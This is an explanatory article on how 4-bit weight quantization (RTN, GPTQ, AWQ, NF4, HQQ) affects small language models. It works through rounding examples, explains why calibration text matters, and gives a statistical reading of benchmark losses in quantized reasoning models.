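# How 4-bit weight quantization affects small language models, and why the damage depends on the input

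## How 4-bit weight quantization works and how its cost is measured

Quantization shrinks a neural network by storing its numbers in fewer bits. After training, language models usually use 16 bits per number. People who want to run one on a phone, a laptop or a cheap graphics card often use a copy with 4 bits per number, which takes up a little over a quarter of the space. Rounding changes almost every number, so the copy will answer some questions differently from the original. In small models (up to about 8 billion parameters), the damage at 4 bits tends to be modest on average, but it can be much worse on individual texts and tasks.

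A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama-3-8B). A stack of layers transforms these lists, and the model uses the result to assign a probability to every possible next token. Most of the computation inside a layer is matrix multiplication, in which each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. The multipliers are the weights, which are set during training and then stay the same whatever text the model reads. The model also computes new numbers for each text, called activations, which pass from one layer to the next.

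A standard layer has seven weight matrices (Jokar, 2026, *Transforms for LLM Quantization*). Four belong to attention, which moves information between tokens, and three to the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. In Llama-3-8B, the MLP matrices hold 80.8% of the weights in the seven. Methods for 4-bit quantization compress these seven matrices. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice of quantizing all seven and leaving every other parameter in BF16, a common 16-bit format.

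In weight-only quantization the activations also stay at 16 bits, so the version with 4-bit weights is called W4A16. This doesn't speed up the arithmetic, but it does speed up generation. A model generating one token at a time has to read all its weights from memory for each token, which takes longer than the multiplying, and 4-bit weights are quicker to read. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a server without a graphics card and got 2.8 tokens per second at 16 bits, compared with 4.4 to 6.8 for four 4-bit files.

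### Sixteen codes and a scale

Four bits can distinguish 16 integer codes, from 0 to 15. To turn codes back into weights, the quantized model also stores a scale *s*, which is the spacing between neighbouring allowed values, and a zero point *z*, which is the code that stands for exactly zero. The simplest method, round-to-nearest (RTN), computes the code *q* and the decoded weight *ŵ* from the original weight *w* like this:

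$$q = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s) + z,\; 0,\; 15\big), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,(q - z)$$

Clipping sets any code below 0 to 0 and any code above 15 to 15. The scale is usually the largest weight minus the smallest, divided by 15, so that the 16 codes just span the weights.

A group of four weights, −0.7, 0.12, 0.33 and 0.8, has a range of 1.5, so the scale is 1.5/15 = 0.1 and the zero point is 7. If the largest weight were 3.8 instead of 0.8, the range would be 4.5, the scale 0.3 and the zero point 2.

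| Original weight | Decoded at scale 0.1 | Error | Decoded at scale 0.3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.7 (code 0) | 0 | −0.6 (code 0) | 0.10 |
| 0.12 | 0.1 (code 8) | 0.02 | 0 (code 2) | 0.12 |
| 0.33 | 0.3 (code 10) | 0.03 | 0.3 (code 3) | 0.03 |
| 0.8, then 3.8 | 0.8 (code 15) | 0 | 3.9 (code 15) | 0.10 |

Three of the four weights have not changed, but one of those three, 0.12, now comes back as 0. A weight like 3.8, which is far larger than its neighbours, is called an outlier, and it causes them to be rounded to a coarser grid. Keeping the scale at 0.1 would not help much, because 3.8 would then come back as 0.8, an error of 3.0 on what may be an important weight.

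Rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step, so the expected squared error is *s*²/12. Tripling the scale therefore multiplies this error by nine. The same formula explains much of the gap between 4-bit and 3-bit quantization. Three bits give only 8 codes, so 7 steps must cover the range that 15 steps cover at 4 bits, and the expected squared error is about 4.6 times as large.

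The standard defence against outliers is to split each row of a weight matrix, thousands of entries long, into groups of neighbouring weights, often 128, and give each group its own scale and zero point. An outlier then coarsens the grid only for its own group, so smaller groups limit the damage more. Jokar measures an outlier's effect by the ratio of the largest value in a group to the group's root-mean-square value. In one example, a single outlier gives a ratio of 3.7 among 16 weights, and the same outlier gives about 6.6 among 128.

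A layer multiplies each weight by an activation, so the effect of a rounding error depends on both the error and the activation. If a weight of 0.12 is rounded to 0, the layer's output is off by 0.012 when the activation is 0.1 and by 2.4 when it is 20. The rounding errors are fixed when the model is quantized, but their effect varies from text to text because the activations depend on the input.

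### How much memory it saves

A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes 3 GB at 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, the codes take 0.75 GB. In the common layout described in *SchurQuant* (2026), each group of weights also stores a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit zero point. For groups of 128, that adds (16 + 4)/128 ≈ 0.16 bits per weight, bringing the total to about 0.78 GB. Groups of 32 would add 0.63 bits per weight and bring the total to 0.87 GB, so very small groups would lose much of the memory saving.

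Real files are larger, because some parameters stay at higher precision. The embedding table, which holds the starting list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, is usually among them. If it held a tenth of the 1.5 billion parameters and stayed at 16 bits, the model would need about 1.0 GB. One of Kurt's 4-bit files of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 69.4% smaller than the 16-bit original, which works out to 4.9 bits per parameter. Running the model also takes memory for a cache of activations from earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. Google's memory table for its Gemma 4 models leaves out this cache. It lists 11.4 GB at 16 bits and 2.9 GB at 4 bits for the smallest model.

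### Formats, and two ways of arriving at them

"4-bit" covers several storage formats. INT4, the scheme worked through above, has 16 evenly spaced values. Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced NF4 in *QLoRA* (2023). Its 16 values are closer together near zero, so that weights with a bell-shaped distribution would use each value equally often. *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) gives NF4's usual group size as 64.

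GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, supports several 4-bit variants. Q4_0 stores one scale for every 32 weights, Q4_1 adds an offset, and the newer Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M divide weights into blocks of 256, each split into smaller groups. Some llama.cpp routines also temporarily round activations to 8 bits, so models in these formats do not always run as strictly W4A16.

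MXFP4 is an industry-standard format that some recent chips can multiply directly. Its codes stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign, and each block of 32 weights shares a scale that must be a power of two. Because of that restriction, the standard rule for choosing the scale can clip the largest value in a block. In the worked group, the rule would pick a scale of 0.5, and 3.8 would come back as 3.0. Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale. *Golden Ruler* (2026) reports that NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per weight, against 4.25 for MXFP4.

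A format specifies how the numbers are stored, but not how to choose them. Post-training quantization takes a trained model and rounds its weights with little or no further training. RTN uses no sample text to do this. The two best-known alternatives, GPTQ and AWQ, first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and choose the rounding based on the recorded activations.

Quantization-aware training runs the model with simulated low-bit weights during training so that the model can adapt to them. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded code, so ordinary training would get no signal about which way to adjust the weight. A common remedy, the straight-through estimator, passes the training signal back as if no rounding had taken place.

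Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* reports that about 5,000 steps of quantization-aware training, with the unquantized model's probabilities as the target, cut the increase in perplexity from Q4_0 quantization by 54%. The workshop paper *Understanding the Difficulty of Low-Precision Post-Training Quantization for LLMs* compared quantization-aware training with post-training quantization on the same amount of data and found that post-training quantization nearly always did worse, most clearly at very low precision. According to *Gemma 4 QAT models*, Google also offers its Gemma 4 models in Q4_0 after quantization-aware training. So two Q4_0 files can differ a good deal in quality even when the original 16-bit models were equally good.

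### Measuring the loss

The most direct measurement asks how well the model predicts existing text. For a text *x* of *T* tokens, the average negative log-likelihood of a model θ is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where the probability is the one the model gives to the actual token, having seen all the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens, so lower is better. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, define the quantization error on a text as the quantized model's NLL minus the NLL of the unquantized one. They computed it separately for each of 10,000 web documents, which makes it possible to see where the damage falls. A single perplexity for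 a whole collection cannot show that.

In *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) quantized Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 4 bits with GPTQ. Perplexity on C4, a collection of web pages, rose from 20.82 to 22.24. This is an average quantization error of about 0.07, which means the model gave each correct token roughly 6% less probability on average. Average accuracy on seven question-answering tasks fell from 58.7% to 57.5%.

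Accuracy on benchmarks is closer to what users care about. Five recur in work on reasoning and code:

- GSM8K has primary-school word problems in arithmetic and basic algebra.
- MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, from easy to hard.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students; Liu and colleagues pool 120 problems from 2022 to 2025 as AIME-120.
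- MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) asks for short Python functions and runs each one against a few tests.
- LiveCodeBench draws on programming contests and keeps adding new problems, so that testers can pick ones published after a model's training.

Small benchmarks are noisy. On 120 problems, a model that solves about half has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so a drop of one or two points on AIME-120 is weak evidence of harm. Equal scores can also hide changes in individual answers. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that scores 75% before and after quantization, even though 15% of the questions have gone from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right.

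The evidence is mixed on how well perplexity can substitute for benchmarks. Chang and colleagues rely mainly on log-likelihood and cite earlier work that found perplexity a reliable indicator for quantized models. But in Kurt's results, three 5-bit files of the same model all had a perplexity of 7.43 on Wikipedia text, yet scored 79.1%, 78.5% and 75.7% on GSM8K. Some of that spread is surely noise, since the best of the three beat the 16-bit model, which scored 77.6%. The two measures can also diverge because the model always continues from the true text in a perplexity test, whereas in a benchmark it continues from its own output, including any mistake it has already made.

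### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

People often explain a quantized model's poor performance on an input by calling the input "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the data used to prepare the model. The term covers three different situations, each of which requires different evidence.

Rare text is text to which the unquantized model assigns low probability. Chang and colleagues found that quantizing to 3 bits did comparatively little harm on web documents of this kind, although one might expect it to do the most harm there.

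Calibration mismatch is a difference between the activations recorded from the calibration data and those that a later text produces. Zhao and colleagues explain that if an input channel (one position in the list of numbers entering a layer) stays near zero throughout calibration, even a large error in its weights barely affects the layer's output. The error does more damage when a new text produces larger values in that channel. Such a text need not be rare. Routine Python code may be very easy for a model to predict and still produce activations quite unlike those from the Wikipedia articles used for calibration. RTN uses no calibration data, so it cannot have this mismatch, even on rare text.

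The phrase can also mean a kind of task or a language on which few people have tested quantized models. The lack of tests doesn't imply that a model will do well or badly there. Kurt's five benchmarks are all in English and none of them tests programming, so a 4-bit model that keeps its scores on them may or may not keep its ability to write Python or answer questions in Swahili.

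## How GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to choose rounded weights

RTN rounds each weight independently. But a layer sums thousands of weighted inputs to compute each output, so rounding errors in the same sum can reinforce each other or cancel out, depending on the activations they multiply. GPTQ and AWQ account for this, but they keep very different amounts of detail from the activations they record, which affects how much they depend on the choice of sample text.

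### Reconstruction loss and the matrix H

Both methods try to keep each layer's output close to what it was before quantization. Let *W* be a layer's original weight matrix, with one row per output number and one column per input channel, and let *Q* be the quantized version. Each of the *n* tokens in the calibration data brings one list of input numbers to the layer, and the matrix *X* holds these lists as its columns. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the two outputs, summed over the output numbers and averaged over the tokens. Zhao and colleagues write it in two equivalent forms:

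$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \frac{1}{n}\lVert QX - WX \rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big((Q-W)\,H\,(Q-W)^\top\big), \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}XX^\top$$

The second form separates the rounding errors, *Q* − *W*, from the text. The loss depends on the text only through *H*, the matrix of second moments. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, *H* has 4,096 × 4,096 entries (about 16.8 million), however long the sample text is.

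The diagonal entry *H*ᵢᵢ is the average squared activation of channel *i*. The off-diagonal entry *H*ᵢⱼ is the average product of the activations in channels *i* and *j*. It is large and positive if the two channels tend to be large together with the same sign, and negative if their signs tend to be opposite. If the errors in one row are *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, that row adds

$$\sum_i \sum_j e_i\, e_j\, H_{ij}$$

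to the loss, and the trace, tr, sums this over all rows.

Suppose a channel's activations are around 0.01 during calibration. Its diagonal entry is about 0.0001, so a weight error of 0.5 adds 0.000025 to the loss. The same error on a channel with activations around 1 adds 0.25, ten thousand times as much. The off-diagonal entries cannot compensate, because the size of *H*ᵢⱼ never exceeds the square root of *H*ᵢᵢ*H*ⱼⱼ. Minimizing this loss therefore does very little to keep weights accurate on channels whose activations are small during calibration.

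Rounding errors in different weights can also cancel each other. If two channels carry nearly equal values on every token, raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 barely changes the output, even when both channels have large activations. GPTQ gets much of its advantage from this cancellation.

### GPTQ, one weight at a time

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, adapted an older and much slower procedure so that it could handle models with billions of parameters. Their method starts from a fixed grid of allowed values and works through each row of the matrix as follows:

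1. Round the next weight, *w*_q, to the nearest allowed value.
2. Shift all the weights in the row that are still unrounded, to compensate for the error.
3. Drop channel *q* from *H* and repeat with the next weight, starting from its shifted value.

The shift in step 2 is

$$\delta = -\,\frac{w_q - \mathrm{quant}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q}$$

where *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of *H* for the channels that remain, including *q*. This is the exact answer to a least-squares problem: with *w*_q stuck at its rounded value, which shift in the other weights brings the layer's output closest to the original?

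A row with two weights is enough to show the procedure. Let the allowed values be the whole numbers, let both weights be 0.4, and let

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two inputs are equally large on average and usually have similar values. RTN rounds both weights to 0. Each error is −0.4, so the loss is 0.16 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.608.

GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0. The inverse of *H* has 5.26 on the diagonal and −4.74 off it, so the formula raises the second weight by 0.4 × 4.74/5.26 = 0.36, to 0.76, which rounds to 1. The errors are −0.4 and +0.6, and the loss is 0.16 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.088.

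| Rounded weights | Squared error in the weights | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), from RTN | 0.32 | 0.608 |
| (0, 1), from GPTQ | 0.52 | 0.088 |
| (1, 0) | 0.52 | 0.088 |
| (1, 1) | 0.72 | 1.368 |

GPTQ's weights are further from the originals than RTN's, yet its loss is about seven times smaller. If the two inputs were exactly equal, only the sum of the weights would affect the output, and GPTQ's sum of 1 is closer to the original 0.8 than RTN's sum of 0. GPTQ keeps this advantage on new text only if the two inputs still move together.

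The loss of 0.088 has two parts. If the second weight could have stayed at 0.76, the loss would have been 0.16 × 0.19 = 0.0304, because the second channel can reproduce all but 19% of the first channel's mean square. Rounding 0.76 to 1 adds 0.24² = 0.0576, and no weight is left to compensate for that. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) derives a general version of this breakdown for GPTQ, which it calls OPTQ. It expresses the total error as a sum of the individual rounding errors, each projected to remove what later weights can compensate for, and uses this sum to bound the total error.

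### Order, damping and speed

The order of rounding makes some difference because the last weights in each row have few or no others left to offset their errors. A common option is to sort the channels by activation size and round the largest first, while many weights can still be adjusted. Chang and colleagues use this setting by default.

The older procedure rounded each row's weights in a separate order, always choosing the weight that would add the least error next. Frantar and colleagues found that this was only slightly better than an arbitrary order. They suggest this is probably because the weights that add the most error are left until few others can still be adjusted to compensate. Using the same order in every row lets GPTQ update the inverse of *H* once per column instead of once per weight, which cuts the work by a factor of about 4,096 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. GPTQ quantized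 the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model in ten minutes on one A100 graphics card.

Frantar and colleagues found that numerical errors from inverting *H* can accumulate and push the remaining weights in the wrong directions, which could ruin a whole layer. Part of their remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ, 1% of the average diagonal entry, to every diagonal entry of *H*. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* treats this as adding artificial rows to the calibration data, each of which activates a single channel, so even a rounding error on a silent channel adds to the total that GPTQ minimizes.

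Heavier damping makes the shifts smaller, and as damping increases without limit, GPTQ approaches RTN. In the two-weight example, the shift becomes 0.36/(1 + λ), so the second weight would round to 0 only if λ exceeded 2.6, which is 260 times the usual value. The usual damping therefore does little to reduce the shifts GPTQ makes based on a strong correlation in the sample text.

GPTQ quantizes a model one block of layers at a time. After quantizing each block, it runs the sample text through the quantized version, so the next block's *H* reflects the errors from earlier blocks. The original experiments used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4 as sample text, about 262,000 tokens in all.

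Frantar and colleagues compared GPTQ with RTN on identical grids, so any difference comes from the choice of codes. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for two older model families:

| Model | 16-bit | RTN, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.63 | 48.17 | 15.47 |
| OPT-2.7B | 12.47 | 16.92 | 12.87 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.10 | 11.39 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 15.39 | 16.97 | 16.48 |
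| BLOOM-3B | 13.48 | 14.76 | 14.20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 11.37 | 12.10 | 11.73 |

GPTQ beats RTN in every row of the table, but the margin ranges from 32.7 points for OPT-1.3B to 0.37 for BLOOM-7.1B. The quantization grids used one scale for each full row of weights. Using a separate scale for each group of 128 weights, now the usual choice, would probably have helped RTN considerably, so the table may overstate GPTQ's advantage in current use.

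### AWQ, one factor per channel

*AWQ* (2023) builds on the observation that some weights matter far more than others, and that protecting only 1% of them greatly reduces the quantization error. These are the weights in channels with large activations, even if the weights themselves are small. AWQ protects them by rescaling the channels, while keeping every weight at 4 bits. Storing the important weights at 16 bits would also work, but hardware handles mixed-precision matrices poorly.

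Multiplying a weight by a factor *c* and dividing its activation by *c* leaves the product unchanged:

$$w\,x = (c\,w)\cdot\frac{x}{c}$$

After quantization, the two sides differ. The typical rounding error depends on the spacing *s* of the allowed values, not on the weight. If the enlarged weight still fits within its group's range, *s* stays the same, and dividing the activation by *c* makes the error's typical effect on the output *c* times smaller. If the enlarged weight widens the range and increases the spacing to *s′*, the typical effect is multiplied by *s′*/(*sc*), and the other weights in the group are rounded more coarsely.

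Take the group −0.7, 0.12, 0.33 and 0.8 again, with a scale of 0.1. Suppose that 0.12 is multiplied by activations of 16 and the other weights by activations of 1. RTN rounds 0.12 to 0.1, which gives an output error of 0.02 × 16 = 0.32. If we first multiply the weight by 4 and divide its activation by 4, the weight becomes 0.48 and rounds to 0.5, while the activation becomes 4. The output error is then 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. A factor of 16 would turn the weight into 1.92, the largest in the group. The scale would rise to about 0.175, so the other three weights would be rounded more coarsely.

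AWQ looks for a compromise that suits the whole matrix, since all the weights in a column share one factor. It first runs the sample text and records *a*ⱼ, the average absolute activation of each channel *j*. It then sets

$$c_j = a_j^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

with a single exponent α for the layer. At α = 0 every factor is 1, which is plain RTN. At α = 0.5 a channel with an average activation of 16 gets a factor of 4. For each candidate α, AWQ rescales the columns, rounds them to nearest and computes the reconstruction loss on the sample text, then keeps the α with the lowest loss. The implementation that Liu and colleagues describe has a second exponent, which lowers the factor for channels whose weights are already large.

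AWQ also searches for clipping limits, because cutting off a group's most extreme values can reduce the overall error by making the grid finer for the rest. It then stores the enlarged weights and folds the division by *c*ⱼ into the operation before the layer, so running the model takes no extra step.

### Why AWQ should depend less on the sample text

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, AWQ computes 4,096 averages from the text and uses the reconstruction loss to choose an exponent and the clipping limits. GPTQ uses all of *H*, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries because it is symmetric. Most of those entries describe how pairs of channels vary together, which AWQ's factors don't take into account.

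In the two-weight example, if both channels have the same average activation, AWQ scales both weights by the same factor. The grid spacing grows by that factor too, so without clipping the weights again round to (0, 0). AWQ doesn't achieve GPTQ's improvement here, but its result doesn't depend on the correlation holding for later inputs. AWQ also rounds each rescaled weight to the nearest allowed value, so without clipping no weight moves by more than half a step on that grid. GPTQ has no such limit, and it moved the second weight by 0.6 when the step was 1. In a long row, a weight can absorb errors from many others before GPTQ rounds it.

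Liu and colleagues studied how these statistics change with the text by comparing a model's activations on Wikipedia articles with those on mathematical and programming problems. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason at length. The same channels had unusually large activations in both cases, so the averages that AWQ relies on carried over fairly well. But the full lists of activations differed between the two sources, and in a two-dimensional plot of 128 tokens from each, the Wikipedia tokens lay apart from the reasoning tokens.

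The plot is weak evidence by itself, because t-SNE, the technique used to make it, can exaggerate the separation between clusters. But GPTQ was also more sensitive than AWQ to the choice of text in the same work's accuracy tests, at 3 bits. The choice of text can still affect AWQ. A channel with small activations in the sample gets a small scaling factor, and if other channels in its group widened the grid spacing, its weights may end up rounded more coarsely than under RTN.

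This difference matters when comparing the two methods. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens that the reasoning models themselves had written while solving math problems. For AWQ, they used 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a general collection of text. GPTQ's scores in these experiments reflect calibration data chosen to resemble the benchmarks, so someone who calibrates it on Wikipedia may not get the same results.

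### Methods without calibration data

RTN sets the rounding scale for each group using only the range of its weights, so it rounds a weight of 0.12 the same way whether the activation multiplied by that weight is typically 0.01 or 20.

NF4 makes use of the typical shape of the weight distribution as well. It divides each block of weights by the largest absolute value in the block, then, in the notation of *LQ-LoRA* (2023), picks the nearest of 16 fixed values *q̃*ᵢ for each weight *u*ⱼ:

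$$c_j = \arg\min_{i}\left|\,\tilde q_i - \frac{u_j}{\max_k |u_k|}\right|$$

Here *c*ⱼ is a code, not an AWQ factor. The 16 values come from the quantiles of a normal distribution and are the same for every block. *QLoRA* notes that fast approximate methods for fitting separate quantiles to each set of weights produce large errors on outliers. Fixed values avoid these approximation errors but cannot adapt to a block whose weights are far from bell-shaped. An outlier in the block still squeezes the other weights towards zero, though NF4's values are densest there.

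Half-quadratic quantization (HQQ) fits the grid to the actual weights in each group. Badri and Shaji proposed it in *Half-Quadratic Quantization of Large Machine Learning Models* as a fast method that needs no calibration data. *Beyond Outliers* (2026) gives its objective as an ℓₚ norm of the weight errors with *p* below 1, which favors a few large errors over many small ones. With *p* = 0.5, one error of 4 counts as √4 = 2, while four errors of 1 count as 4 in total. Squared error would favor the four small errors instead, counting them as 4 in total and the single large error as 16. HQQ can therefore leave an outlier badly rounded if this lets most of the group fit the grid better.

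*Beyond Outliers* presents both the scale and the zero point in HQQ as adjustable. According to *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025), the solver adjusts only the zero point, which slides the 16 allowed values up or down without changing their spacing. This makes HQQ very fast. *Towards Green AI* (2026) cites a report by HQQ's developers that they quantized a 70-billion-parameter model to 2 bits in under five minutes. The developers also report that, with groups of 64 weights, HQQ's perplexity on Llama-2-13B is similar to GPTQ's and AWQ's, but that model is larger than the small models discussed here.

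RTN, NF4 and HQQ use no sample text, so they cannot overfit to it. *SINQ* (2025), which introduces another calibration-free method, recommends calibration only where the extra time and the risk of overfitting are acceptable. But without sample text, RTN, NF4 and HQQ cannot favour the channels where rounding errors do the most damage, and their rounding errors still do more harm on some texts than on others.

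The two kinds of method can be combined. GPTQ can work with almost any grid of allowed values, and *SINQ* combines its own rescaling of the weights with AWQ's calibration.

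## Reasoning models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters at 4 and 3 bits

A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. Liu and colleagues measured how much GPTQ and AWQ degrade seven of these models. DeepSeek made six of them by distillation, in this case by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from its much larger model R1. Alibaba trained the seventh, QwQ-32B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers. Only three of the seven have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the larger ones are included here for contrast.

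Liu and colleagues quantized the weights in groups of 128 and ran each model on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME-120, LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). They drew each token at random from the model's probabilities, sharpened somewhat (a "temperature" of 0.6), so the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. The table gives the average accuracy over the five benchmarks, in percent, and the change after quantization, in percentage points.

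| Model | BF16 | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 3-bit | GPTQ, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 48.72 | −1.36 | −2.13 | −16.58 | −10.65 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 63.30 | −1.13 | +0.57 | −6.76 | −4.46 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 59.70 | −3.41 | −1.60 | −13.39 | −26.97 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 71.88 | −1.94 | −1.59 | −5.31 | −2.79 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 74.49 | −0.82 | −1.76 | −3.23 | −4.77 |
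| QwQ-32B | 78.02 | −1.57 | −0.09 | −5.23 | −2.18 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 74.08 | −2.59 | −3.27 | −7.23 | −9.30 |

Liu and colleagues call a loss of up to 1 point "lossless", 1 to 3 points "fair" and a larger loss "risky", and they judge each bit width by the better of its GPTQ and AWQ scores. By that rule, 4-bit weights are lossless for three models and fair for the other four, so their summary of W4A16 as lossless is a little generous. Taking the better of two noisy scores also inflates the result, and would do so by about 0.7 points on average if the two methods were equally good.

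### How much of the loss could be chance

If a model answers *n* problems once each and gets a fraction *p* right, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 1.5B model in BF16 solved 26 of the 120 AIME problems (21.67%), with a standard error of 3.8 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 5.3 points, so a gap would have to reach roughly 10 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The AWQ version with 4-bit weights solved 28 problems, a gain of 1.7 points, which is too small to show that quantization improved the model's mathematics.

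This calculation assumes one answer per problem. The code Liu and colleagues released runs three random seeds by default, but every AIME score they published corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 120, which would be very unlikely if the scores were averages over three runs.

The five-benchmark averages are less noisy. Combining the standard errors of the five scores gives a standard error of 1.2 points for the 1.5B model's average and about 1.3 for most of the others. A change in the average must reach 3.3 to 3.7 points, depending on the model, to pass the same threshold. None of the fourteen 4-bit changes in the table is that large, but eleven of the fourteen 3-bit changes are.

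These margins are probably somewhat too wide, because they treat the two scores as independent even though both versions were tested on the same problems. A problem that neither version can solve adds nothing to the difference between their scores. Calculating the exact margin would require each version's answers to the individual problems.

Across the models, thirteen of the fourteen 4-bit scores are lower than the corresponding BF16 scores. The average change is −1.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.6 after accounting for each model's two quantized versions sharing one BF16 score. So 4-bit weights do seem to lower these models' scores, but the results are too noisy to show which models lose more.

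Later studies have begun to run each problem more than once. *RECAP* (2026), which tests a method for quantizing activations as well as weights, averages three evaluations for its more detailed comparisons on MATH-500 and AIME-120. Averaging three runs cuts the variance from random token choice to a third, but 120 problems is still a small sample of math problems.

### A second run of the same recipe

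Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested five of the same models with the same group size, temperature and sources of calibration data. Their changes in average accuracy were:

| Model | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 3-bit | GPTQ, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | −2.2 | −3.3 | −19.5 | −10.7 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | −1.3 | +1.6 | −6.2 | −7.5 |
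| Distilled Llama 8B | −3.2 | −0.8 | −14.5 | −11.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | −0.3 | +2.0 | −4.0 | −5.3 |
| QwQ-32B | −0.9 | −1.0 | −6.1 | −6.4 |

Their AIME scores are slightly noisier than those of Liu and colleagues. Both groups name the same set of 120 problems, but the noisier scores are all multiples of 1/90, so they seem to be computed from 90 answers.

The average 4-bit change for these five models is −0.9 points in this run, compared with −1.4 in the earlier one. Two of the individual losses look more believable because they appeared in both runs. The Llama 8B model lost over 3 points with 4-bit AWQ both times, although the second loss is only about 1.6 standard errors. The 1.5B model lost accuracy in all four 4-bit comparisons, and much of the loss was on LiveCodeBench. Both of its 4-bit versions solved 35 of 268 problems in the first run, compared with 43 for the BF16 model. In the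 second run, both solved 34, compared with 47 for BF16.

Neural Magic (2025), a company that develops software for running compressed models, tested the DeepSeek distilled models with 4-bit weights. It also singled out the 1.5B model, which accounted for most of a slight drop in scores on AIME and GPQA-Diamond.

The most dramatic result in the first table was the Llama 8B model's 27-point loss with 3-bit GPTQ, but the loss was only 11.6 points in the other run. On GSM8K, the model scored 48.3% for Liu and colleagues and 85.4% for Lotfi and colleagues. Random variation in the answers can't explain a 37-point gap on 1,319 questions, so the two quantized models must have been different. Both teams calibrated GPTQ on randomly selected model-written solutions, so they almost certainly used different text, and their software may have differed too. The formula above doesn't account for this variation.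 Its standard error applies only to the quantized copy that was tested, and another copy made with the same recipe may do better or worse.

### Do smaller models lose more?

Liu and colleagues conclude that smaller reasoning models tend to degrade more under quantization. At 3 bits, this holds within each family. Averaged over AWQ and GPTQ, the Qwen models lose 13.6 points at 1.5B, 5.6 at 7B and about 4 at both 14B and 32B. The Llama models lose 20.2 points at 8B and 8.3 at 70B. The 8B still loses more than the 70B if we replace its suspicious GPTQ result with the one from the second run.

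The pattern does not hold across model families. At 3 bits, the 70B Llama model loses more than the 7B Qwen model under either method.

At 4 bits, there is no visible trend with model size. The 70B model has the largest average loss, 2.9 points, and the 7B has the smallest, 0.3. The 70B model's individual losses of 2.59 and 3.27 points are about the same as the 8B model's 3.41 and 1.60. Chance could account for all of these differences. The 1.5B model may well be more fragile than the 7B, given the second run and Neural Magic's tests, but these results give little support to the idea that 4-bit damage shrinks steadily as models grow.

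For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at fewer bits is still usually better than a smaller one at higher precision. At 3 bits, QwQ-32B and the distilled Qwen 32B each take up about 14.5 GB, roughly the same as the 7B model in BF16, and they scored around 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

### Does reinforcement learning make a model more fragile?

The evidence that quantization harms models trained with reinforcement learning more than distilled ones comes mainly from one pair, QwQ-32B and the distilled Qwen 32B. With 3-bit AWQ, QwQ solved 18 fewer AIME problems than in BF16, and the distilled model solved 12 fewer. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning produces highly specialized behaviour that small disturbances disrupt more easily, whereas distillation produces more stable representations.

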